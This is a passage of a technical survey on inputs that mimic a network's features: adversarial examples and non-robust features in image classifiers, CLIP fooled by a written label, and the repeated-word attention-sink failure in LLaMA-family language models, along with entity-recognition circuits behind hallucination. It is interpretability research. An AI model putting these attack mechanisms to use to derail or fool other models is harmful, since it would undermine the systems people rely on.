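| Data for training the second network | CIFAR-10 | Nine animal groups from ImageNet |
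|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11 percent on the animal groups. In the fixed version, a network that had learned only the visible objects would label every real dog "cat" and score near zero. Ilyas and colleagues measured this tendency by shifting the test labels in the same way as the training labels. The second network matched the shifted labels on 16.2 percent of photographs and the true labels on 43.7 percent, so the imperceptible changes had influenced it more than the visible objects had.

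Another comparison made the changes with an adversarially trained network, which such small alterations rarely fool. The second network's answers then matched the true labels on only 5.8 percent of images and the shifted labels on 65.5 percent. Because the changes contained no useful fragile cues, the second network learned from what people can see.

These results also answer part of Nakkiran's objection. A feature could count as non-robust merely because it adds a fragile, useless term to a robust one. If all non-robust features were like this, an attack would flip only the useless terms, and a network trained on the altered photographs would learn nothing about real ones. Since the second network learned to classify real photographs, some non-robust features must be informative in themselves.

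The random version is weaker evidence than it appears. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack toward "cat" may also slightly strengthen robust features of cats, and with random labels nothing cancels this out. He trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on real photographs was 23.5 percent after training on the random set and 6.8 percent, which is below chance, after training on the fixed set. Robust features therefore explain some of the result with random labels, perhaps more than Goh's simple classifier could detect, but they don't explain the result with fixed labels.

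Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment, obtaining 62 percent accuracy with random labels and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeated it with universal perturbations, where one pattern of changes has to work on many photographs. The best second network reached 23.2 percent accuracy, compared with 74.5 percent for changes tailored to each photograph. A shared pattern evidently carries some information about the classes, but much less than tailored changes do.

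Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, where they ran the random version of the experiment on five datasets. The second network reached 59.2 percent accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11 percent, and 81.6 percent for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50 percent. They used only random labels, so Goh's objection applies, and some of this accuracy may come from robust features.

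Mouton and colleagues also tested whether fragile features fail on images that nobody has altered to fool a network. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on clean images and on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar damage:

| Training and test images | Tissue slides | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 76.1% | 72.6% |
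| Ordinary training, damaged images | 24.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training, damaged images | 45.8% | 60.9% |

The ordinary networks did better than the adversarially trained ones on clean images and much worse on damaged ones, except on the pneumonia set, where adversarial training did not help on damaged images. This suggests that some cues an attacker can exploit also fail when an image is merely unusual. But the damage was artificial, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and Mouton and colleagues did not test scans from a different hospital or machine, which would be more realistic unusual inputs.

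Li and colleagues doubt that the fragile patterns should be called useful. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three learn from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden patches or removing noise. A simple classifier then had to recognise the objects from what each network had learned. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

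"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But those features came from a network trained with labels, so it isn't surprising that they suit that kind of training best. For a classifier trained with labels, a shortcut that works on ordinary images is enough to cause false activations on unusual ones.

### Attacks that exploit one network's quirks

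Some adversarial examples contain no cue that other networks can learn. Nakkiran designed attacks to fool one network and no other. At each step, he changed the image to make the target network more likely to give the wrong answer and ten other networks more likely to give the right one. The attacks still fooled the target network more than 98 percent of the time. Under one type of limit on the changes, his attacks made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for ordinary attacks.

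He then repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with the labels shifted so that each class always had the same wrong label. The second network classified 33.2 percent of real photographs correctly after training on ordinary attacks, but only 2.8 percent after training on his. In the latter case, its answers matched the shifted labels for 70.8 percent of the photographs. It had learned to recognize the visible objects under their wrong names, because the altered pixels gave it no better way to predict the labels.

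Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile cues. Each image was entirely black or white, apart from a little noise, and 10 percent of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But once a network had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel could make it misclassify almost all test images. The same network was robust after its first pass through the training data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

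Engstrom and colleagues accept these results but reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed only that enough do for the problem to remain after the network's quirks are fixed.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds are by showing each successful attack to four other networks, identical except for their random starting weights. They compared the shift in the four networks' average output with the typical difference between real photographs of the two classes. If the shift was less than a tenth of that difference, the attack was probably exploiting a quirk of the target network. About 40 percent of successful attacks fell below this threshold with changes of up to 3/255 per pixel, compared with 0.2 percent at 8/255. Quirks thus matter mostly when only small changes are allowed, and larger attacks tend to exploit something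 the networks share.

Random changes to the image also affect ordinary attacks and attacks designed not to transfer differently. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked images. Ordinary attacks kept their false label 95 percent of the time, whereas with attacks designed not to transfer, the network returned to the correct label in 86 percent of cases. Mirroring or cropping a photograph is therefore an easy first test of an unexplained false activation. If the activation disappears, it is less likely to come from a cue that the network reliably uses.

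### What do the altered pixels contain?

The results so far leave open what the informative part of an ordinary attack is. It could be a pattern that accompanies the class in the data but has nothing to do with what people recognise, such as a trace of how people collected the photographs. It could also be a small part of something meaningful. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, give the example of a cat's whiskers, which are easy to disturb and don't look like anything recognisable on their own. They call these parts entangled with the larger pattern. The attack could instead work through interference between overlapping feature directions.

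All three can explain why a network learns from photographs that look mislabelled:

| Explanation | What the attack adds to a dog to make it a "cat" | Why the second network recognises real cats |
|---|---|---|
| A quirk of one network | Changes that matter only to that network | It shouldn't |
| Patterns unrelated to what people see | A faint pattern common in cat photographs | Real cat photographs contain the pattern |
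| Small parts of meaningful patterns | Traces of whiskers or fur | Real cats have whiskers and fur |
| Interference | A little of many features that overlap with "cat" | The mixture includes some of the "cat" feature itself |

Gorton and Lewis offer the last explanation in a single line, saying that attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits. This explanation could work because the best attack on a feature changes that feature more than any other. A second network trained on many such mixtures could therefore learn the association between the "cat" feature and the label "cat", along with many weaker and less reliable ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

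Nakkiran's experiment distinguishes a quirk of one network from the other three explanations, because the second network learned nothing about real photographs from his attacks. To test whether fragile features are unrelated patterns or small parts of meaningful ones, Springer and colleagues trained networks on mislabelled images, so that the networks would rely on fragile features. They then tested these networks on images built by the matching procedure described above to contain only robust features. If the fragile features were unrelated to the robust ones, the networks should have done no better than chance. Those trained with fixed wrong labels should have done worse than chance, because any robust features they had learned would point to the wrong class.

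The evidence for entanglement is fairly clear on the nine animal groups but slight on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with fixed wrong labels classified 22 to 25 percent of the animal images correctly, about twice the chance rate of 11 percent. On CIFAR-10, they classified only 11 to 14 percent correctly when a robust network had supplied the activations, against a chance rate of 10 percent.

The later finding by Crawford and colleagues complicates this test. If images made with a robust network still contain fragile features, the tested networks may have recognised those features. Springer and colleagues could answer that the two kinds of feature are entangled, so an image of a recognisable cat also contains the small details that a fragile feature responds to. They also report that attacks made with robust networks transfer to other networks better than attacks made with ordinary ones, which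 is expected if disturbing the larger pattern also disturbs its parts.

Their test doesn't separate small parts from interference. If an attack toward "cat" adds some of the "cat" feature itself, a network trained on such attacks should also do better than chance on images that contain only robust cat features. The four-network test of Crawford and colleagues doesn't separate the two either. They take transfer as a sign that an attack uses features of the data, but attacks that work through interference can also transfer, as they did in the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues.

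Giving a network more capacity without changing its data should reduce interference but not remove a cue in the data. Stevinson and colleagues found that widening the last layer of their image classifiers hardly helped. This is some evidence against interference in that layer, but not against interference in earlier layers.

The explanations may describe different stages of the same process. Elimadi built data with 30 strong features (values up to 6) and 70 weak ones (values up to 0.2) to represent robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training made toy networks drop all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones at all four sparsity levels tested. At two of those levels, ordinary training dropped none of the weak features. So non-robust features in the data can increase superposition, and therefore interference.

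The exact match is less impressive than it sounds because the attacks were large compared with the weak features. An attack could be up to a tenth as long as an average input, and the strong features account for most of that input's length. At the highest sparsity he tested, an attack could have a length of roughly 1, five times the largest value a weak feature can have. An attack of that size can completely swamp a weak feature, so the feature is of little use to a network trained to withstand such attacks. Real fragile features may not be so easy to separate from robust ones by strength alone.

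The mislabelled-image experiment shows that ordinary attacks contain information about the class they imitate. It doesn't show whether that information consists of traces people would find meaningless, fragments they would recognise if enlarged, or small amounts of many overlapping features. A given network may well use all three.

### Written words as mimics

A cue can also be large and easy to see. CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) described units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

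A label naming an object can activate the feature for that object even when the object isn't there. During training on captions, recognizing the word helps the network find the right caption, because captions often name the product or place whose name is visible in the picture. The cue fails when the word doesn't match the object, which is probably rare in captioned photographs.

A written word can be a robust cue as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. Its letters survive tiny changes to the pixels, so training a network to withstand such changes doesn't teach it to ignore the word. The label also doesn't have to exploit interference or a quirk of one network. To check that the word is responsible, a researcher could leave the apple unchanged and replace the label with a blank one, a nonsense word or the name of a different object. If the object feature activates only for the matching word,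 the paper and its position aren't the cause. The philosophical question is then the same as with the cow at night, namely whether the feature misrepresents the apple or correctly represents "an iPod or its name".

### Images that match a network's activations

Researchers can also search for mimics directly, without starting from a recognisable object. Ilyas and colleagues did this with a matching procedure that can start from either random noise or photographs. The resulting images resembled the original photographs when they used a robust network, but not when they used an ordinary one. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, the images produced with an ordinary network looked like noise.

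Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call images made in this way model metamers, after the term for colours that look identical to people but consist of different mixtures of light. In *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, they found that people often could not recognise metamers made from a network's later layers, and other networks often couldn't either. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network rather than required by the task.

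A detector could distinguish the cow at night from a horse because their activation vectors differ in other directions, such as the one for darkness. A perfect metamer, however, has the same activation vector as the natural image at the matched layer, so every feature, probe and detector that reads only that layer must give the same result for both. In practice the match is approximate, so small differences may remain, but a more dependable detector would have to use the pixels, an earlier layer or a second network.

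## Repeated words that a language model takes for the start of a text

In several language models, the activation vector for the last word in a long run of the same word is almost identical to the vector for that word alone at the start of a text, which makes the two inputs close to metamers. These models have a few neurons that normally activate strongly for the first token, and the repeated words activate them as well. When asked to keep repeating a word, such a model may stop and produce unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to those neurons, working mostly with LLaMA-2 7B.

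### The attention sink

Tokens in a transformer exchange information only in its attention layers. Each of these layers has many attention heads, and each head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares token i's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including i, then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Its output for token i is the weighted average of the values:

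oᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

No token can attend to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is always 1, and the attention output is its own value vector.

In most attention heads, later tokens place much of their attention weight on the first token, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They attribute it to the rule that a token's attention weights must sum to 1. Even when no earlier token is relevant, the weight must go somewhere, and every later token can attend to the first.

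In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted an attention head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 percent of its attention on average. In LLaMA-2 7B, 92 percent of heads did on ordinary text and 90 percent did on random tokens. The first token's value vectors are unusually short, so attending to it adds little to a head's output. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attending to the first token is useful because it keeps a model from mixing too much information between tokens.

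A trained model can depend heavily on its sink. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2 13B on a book while keeping only the 1,024 most recent tokens available to it. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, was 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, perplexity was 5.4. Replacing those first four tokens with four line breaks gave 5.6. The model needs tokens at the start to attend to, but it hardly matters which tokens they are.

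### How the circuit marks the first token

In LLaMA-2, the circuit begins in the first attention layer. The queries and keys there are nearly at right angles, from which Yona and colleagues conclude that each token mostly attends to tokens other than itself. A later token's output is therefore a mixture of other tokens' values. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value, and this difference marks it as the first token.

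After attention, each layer processes every token separately in a part called the MLP, whose units are called neurons. In the data that Yona and colleagues plotted, neuron 912 in the first layer's MLP perfectly separated first tokens from later ones.

The MLP in the second layer then turns the mark into a very large vector. Yona and colleagues found two neurons responsible, numbers 7890 and 10411, which they call sink neurons. Each one projects the token's vector x onto two directions, multiplies the results, and adds its own output vector to the residual stream in proportion:

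contribution = σ(w₁ · x) × (w₂ · x) × w_out

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If both projections are large and grow tenfold, the contribution grows about a hundredfold, so a moderate mark can produce a very large vector.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, give figures for this step in a smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-1B. One number in the input to its second-layer MLP was 8.8 for the first token of a random sequence and about 1 or less for the others. Squaring increases that ninefold gap to almost eightyfold. The largest numbers in the resulting vector can reach about 400. When Mao and colleagues fed this MLP random vectors, the output was huge if they moved the largest value into the vector position that had held the 8.8, but not if they moved it into either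 of two other positions.

Each layer rescales a token's vector to a standard length before using it, so later layers don't respond to the vector's size directly. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that a few huge coordinates dominate the vector, so rescaling shrinks everything else in it to almost nothing and makes any two tokens with such vectors nearly identical. Their keys become nearly identical as well, and in many heads the queries of other tokens point in roughly the same direction as that key. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the angle between keys and queries attracts attention, rather than the keys' length, since the first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens.

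### Why a run of one word gets the same mark

If a text consists only of copies of one word, the first attention layer gives every copy the same output as the first token, because a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Gu and colleagues prove that all the copies then have identical vectors in every layer, which makes each one an exact metamer of the first token. The proof covers models in which a token's position affects only the attention scores, including LLaMA and Mistral.

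Usually, though, a run follows other text, such as an instruction to repeat the word. Suppose that k prefix tokens with an average value of p come before n copies of a word with value v. If the last copy attends equally to every token, its output is

o = n/(n + k) × v + k/(n + k) × p

If a head weights all tokens equally, a prefix of k tokens followed by n copies of the repeated token gets k/(n + k) of the attention, a share that shrinks as n grows. Heads that favour tokens other than the repeated one give the prefix a larger share, so the table, which uses a four-token prefix, also covers the case where each prefix token gets ten times the weight of each copy.

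| Copies in the run | Prefix share, equal weights | Prefix share, tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.6% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 28.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 3.8% |

Tenfold weight doesn't stop the prefix from fading, but the run has to be ten times as long to have the same effect.

Yona and colleagues prove in general that, for a fixed prefix followed by n copies of a token, the model's vector for the last copy converges, as n grows, to its vector for that token alone. The proof starts with one layer, where the attention weight on any single token is at most e^δ/n, and δ is a constant that limits how far the attention scores can differ. If the prefix has k tokens and no value vector is longer than r, the output for the last copy differs from the repeated token's value vector v by at most 2rk·e^δ/n. Each further layer can magnify this difference only by a bounded factor, so it still goes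 to zero.

The theorem doesn't specify how long a run has to be, and e^δ could be so large that the output would approach its limit only in texts far longer than a model can process. To check whether the effect appears sooner, Yona and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 a short prefix followed by up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". The output of the first attention layer moved clearly toward its output for the single word.

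### Testing the circuit

If the explanation is right, the residual-stream vectors of repeated words should grow as long as those of first tokens. Yona and colleagues measured the vectors' lengths for three words in LLaMA-2. The vectors grew longer as the words were repeated more times, and approached the length of the vector for the special token that opens every text, far above the average length for words from Shakespeare.

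An ablation experiment linked those long vectors to the sink neurons. The input contained 1,200 copies each of several tokens, including "one", "the" and "dust". Setting the sink neurons to zero greatly shortened the vectors of both the repeated tokens and the opening token. So the same neurons respond to the real first token and to the repeated tokens that the model mistakes for it. Similar ablations worked in LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

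Ablation removes the ordinary attention sink too, which a model needs, so Yona and colleagues designed a narrower correction. It records the value of a sink neuron at the second token, where the neuron is normally quiet, and imposes this value at every later position. The first token keeps its own value. They tested the corrected models on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Copies needed to produce a sink | Sink neurons found | Average change in score after the correction |
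|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 | −0.3 points |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | +0.2 points |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 | −0.7 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | not reported |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. That seems fair for LLaMA-2, where no score fell by more than 0.2 points. In Mistral all five scores fell, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, which could reflect a small but real loss of ability. Yona and colleagues give examples of the correction keeping a model repeating its word, but no success rate.

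The correction also relies on the second token not being a mimic. If a text has no opening token and starts directly with the run, the first two tokens have identical vectors, and the correction would copy the sink value to every position. Some sequences without exact repetition have the same effect as a run, so checking for repeated words isn't a complete defence either.

Repetition did not produce a sink for every word; in LLaMA-2, it failed for "Another", "bit" and "dust". The heads probably give the prefix so much weight for these three words that the runs were too short to produce a sink. The words themselves would probably activate the sink neurons at the start of a text. When Sun and colleagues put each of LLaMA-2's 32,000 vocabulary items in first position, 99.65 percent produced the very large vector, and the exceptions were mostly rare characters.

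The last step, from misplaced sinks to unrelated text, is the least certain. Yona and colleagues say that the extra sinks disrupt normal processing, but they don't trace how. One possible reason is that the rescaling described by Sun and colleagues makes all tokens with the very large vector nearly alike, which may make it hard for later layers to distinguish which word the model was repeating.

### Later experiments on the mark

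Later work has tested the most important claim, that a token gets the mark by attending only to itself. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything earlier. That token became a new sink in both LLaMA-2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also identified neuron 7890 in LLaMA-2 by a different method, based on the unusual size of its weights.

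Li and colleagues then found that the token became a sink when they increased the distance between its unmixed output and the average value vector. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not have this effect, so length alone isn't enough. They use this result to explain why repeated words become sinks, since averaging copies of one word leaves the output unchanged, whereas averaging the values of different words pulls it toward the average value vector.

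Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, forced the 16th token of ordinary English text to attend only to itself. They used the measure of Gu and colleagues, the share of heads in which a token receives more than 30 percent of the attention:

| Model | 16th token, unchanged | 16th token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
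| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Changing only the three layers after the first gave at least 90 percent of the full effect, as expected if the mark forms early. By contrast, giving the first token's key a later token's position code hardly weakened the ordinary sink in any model.

Kiya and colleagues also used repeated words and found that the very large vectors appeared at every position in sequences of 64 identical tokens. A single different token near the start prevented them at all later positions. This effect was clear in the two Llama models and Qwen2, but weaker and dependent on the words in Mistral and Pythia. If the attention heads weighted all tokens equally, the different token would get only 1.6 percent of the weight by the end of the sequence. Since it still had an effect, the heads probably gave it much more weight than the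 copies, which would help explain why Yona and colleagues needed runs of hundreds or thousands of repeated tokens.

When Gu and colleagues filled a text with one repeated token, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell to zero in LLaMA and Mistral. This is consistent with the earlier findings, because every position had a very large vector and the attention was spread among them. If attention were spread evenly over 64 tokens, the first would receive about 7 percent on average, well below the 30 percent threshold. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports the same uniformity in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, where repetition made the tokens' vectors nearly equal in length across positions.

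### Other triggers and other circuits

Some other tokens in ordinary text partly resemble the first one. Sun and colleagues found that periods and line breaks attend strongly to themselves in early layers, whatever precedes them, and can then develop the same very large vector as the first token. The sink neurons may therefore respond to tokens that attend almost only to themselves, rather than to tokens that come first. If so, their activation for a repeated word may not be an error. The correction would presumably remove the sinks at periods and line breaks along with the unwanted ones.

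Researchers still disagree about the details of the amplification. Sun and colleagues assume that σ changes almost nothing for the tokens that get the very large vector. Mao and colleagues checked six models from four families and found that this was approximately true in only one. They keep the squaring in their own account, but σ can switch some neurons off.

GPT-2, an older model, has a different circuit. It adds a learned position vector to each token at the input, so two copies of a word already differ when they enter the first layer, and the theorem doesn't apply. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) replaced the first token's position vector with the second's, and average attention to the first token fell from 56 to 2 percent. Erasing the first token's identity while keeping its position vector left the sink intact. Repeated words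 should be much less likely to trigger a circuit that depends on position. In line with this, Gu and colleagues found that GPT2-XL, a larger version, kept a sink at the first token in 62 percent of heads when the whole text was one repeated token.

A model can also have a sink without the very large vectors. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters using different methods of rescaling activations. One change reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46 to 42 percent and perplexity stayed about the same. Li and colleagues suppressed the sink in much smaller models by rescaling each head's output, and these models predicted text slightly better than the standard ones. A language model can evidently learn to write fluently without a sink, although Llama-2 13B collapsed without its first tokens because it had learned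 to rely on them. The convergence theorem covers any transformer whose position code affects only attention scores, so repetition could still make a word's vector resemble that of the word alone. But without neurons that amplify the resemblance, repetition might do much less harm.

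## Familiar names that a language model takes for known facts

A person's name can act as a cue that a language model knows facts about them, much as a green background can act as a cue for a frog in a photograph. Names that appear often in a model's training data usually come with many facts, so a model that recognises a name can often answer questions about the person. But it can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact requested. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a circuit in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in which recognising a name switches off the model's tendency to decline a question. They found a case where this led the model to make up an answer, an error known as a hallucination.

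### Declining by default

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, which rewards plausible guesses. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the text was not formatted as a chat, although Batkin is a made-up name. Later training teaches the model to avoid such guesses when it acts as an assistant. When the researchers asked the same question in a chat, the response was an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

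To see what produced the apology, the researchers used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and describes what the model's MLP layers compute. They used the transcoder's features to draw an attribution graph, which maps how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others for one prompt and one output token.

In the Batkin graph, a group of "can't answer" features pushes the model to apologise. These features are partly activated by others that are active on almost any chat prompt, so declining is the default, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains. A group of "unknown name" features adds to the push, and these also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since a general feature for first names helps activate them. Other features push the model to name a sport, but less strongly.

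When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These weaken or turn off the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Both results fit the account, but the account also predicts that activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question would make the model decline, which did not happen.

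The changes also had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activations to have a notable effect. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the circuit. A large change shows that a direction can change the answer, but other parts of the network may matter more at ordinary strength.

### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

The researchers then looked for a hallucination that they had not caused. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not name one with confidence.

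None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active on the Batson prompt. When the researchers activated them, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features weakened and the model invented a paper. Stronger activation increased the effect. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were already active, though more weakly than on the Jordan prompt. When the researchers inhibited them substantially, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features grew stronger and the model eventually declined to answer.

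A simplified version of the circuit, with made-up numbers, shows how weak activation of the "known" features can be enough to make the model answer. Let k be that activation. The "unknown name" features have activation u = max(0, 1 − 2k), and the "can't answer" features have activation c = max(0, 1 + u − 3k), where the 1 in the second formula is the default input from the chat format. The model declines if c is above zero.

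| Question | k | u | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | 0 | 1 | 2 | Declines |
| Jordan's sport | 1 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| A paper by Karpathy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| The same, with k reduced to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Declines |

Changing the weight on k from 3 to 1.5 would make the model decline the Karpathy question, where c = 0.25, and still answer the one about Jordan. But if k depends only on the name, the model would also decline to say what field Karpathy works in, even though it apparently has that information, since it named a paper from that field. The same problem arose with the half-hidden horse and the cow at night, where no threshold could separate two inputs with the same readout. In the real model, the "known answer" features may respond to the question as well as the name, but graphs of a few prompts aren't enough to determine how much.

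Whether the Karpathy prompt causes a false activation depends on what the features' usual trigger is. If the trigger is a familiar name, the activation is correct, because the model has evidently learned something about Karpathy. If the trigger is a question the model can answer, the prompt is a mimic, because it contains the kind of name that usually appears in such questions but the model doesn't have the answer. The features' effect on the rest of the circuit fits only the second description, because they remove the main obstacle to answering. The model then produces a plausible guess. A feature can therefore detect familiarity accurately and still cause an error when the circuit treats familiarity as a sign of knowledge.

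Anthropic calls such cases a "misfire", which happens when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy case is less extreme because the model knew his field, which made its wrong answer more believable. The researchers leave open whether the circuit reflects deeper knowledge of what the model knows or only a guess based on the name's familiarity.

### Finding the signal in Gemma 2

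The Claude circuit is consistent with an earlier finding in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, roughly 7,500 to 10,900 of each. They asked the model for facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

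They then used SAEs to read the activations at the last token of each name. They calculated a separation score for every SAE feature by subtracting the share of unknown entities that activate it from the share of known ones. A feature active on 90 percent of known players and 5 percent of unknown players would score 0.85 for players. To find a feature that worked for all four types of entity, they took each feature's lowest score across the types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. For unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction and chose a feature the same way. The features that separated the two groups best were in the middle layers, from about the ninth of 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B.

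The unknown-entity feature activates for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and for the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". At least in these examples, closely resembling a familiar name isn't enough for the model to treat a name as known. As expected, the feature was also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended.

Such tests can't show whether the features track familiarity or knowledge, because the researchers chose data in which the two mostly go together. They left out entities about which the model got exactly one fact right, although those are the most likely to have familiar names but missing facts. They also counted a film as "known" if the model gave at least two right answers, even when they had asked about as many as six attributes.

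Ferrando and colleagues tested the effect on refusals by putting 100 questions about unknown entities of each type to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of them. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell greatly when the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-entity direction. The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

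The SAEs had been trained on the base model, which had not yet learned to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed an existing signal. This could explain why the signal is an imperfect guide to what the model knows. Recognizing a familiar name can help a model that only predicts text, whether or not it could answer a particular question about the person.

As in Claude, the interventions were strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. Stronger steering did not always produce more refusals. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. The steered model declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, but at 500 it began to describe him as a professional soccer player.

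The features also affect how facts reach the answer. In Gemma 2, certain attention heads in later layers copy facts from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduces this attention even when the name is famous. A steered model may therefore decline a question about a famous player partly because the fact no longer reaches the end of the prompt.

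Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for signs that an answer would be wrong. They compared right and wrong answers from the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, leaving out refusals. They read the activations after the question but before the answer. The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which is better than guessing but leaves many errors undetected. On ordinary text, this feature activates for phrases about undisclosed information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

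### Recognising a name and getting the facts right

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and correctness on the same names. The study used four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Brzezinka asked the models to say in one sentence who or what each name referred to, and read their activations at the last token of the question, before they answered.

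One of his measures, which needs no training, is the effective number of active neurons in an MLP layer. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ², and the effective number is 1 / Σ pᵢ². This equals 4 if four neurons are equally active and the rest are silent. The idea was that recalling something familiar might involve fewer neurons than processing an unfamiliar name.

The better of this measure and a related one separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and model, and a linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Strange spellings in the invented names can't explain most of this separation, because the measures separated famous names from real but obscure ones about equally well.

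To measure correctness for the athletes, Brzezinka sampled five answers per name and had another language model grade them. Under strict grading, the grader judged only whether each answer was correct. Lenient grading allowed omissions and answers cut off at the length limit, but still counted invented achievements as errors. The last column of the table covers only the 42 famous athletes. It gives the probe's score for separating those whose five answers were all correct under lenient grading from the rest.

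| Bielik model | Famous or invented, probe AUROC | All five correct, strict | All five correct, lenient | Right or wrong, probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0.681 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 0.762 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 0.706 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 0.929 |

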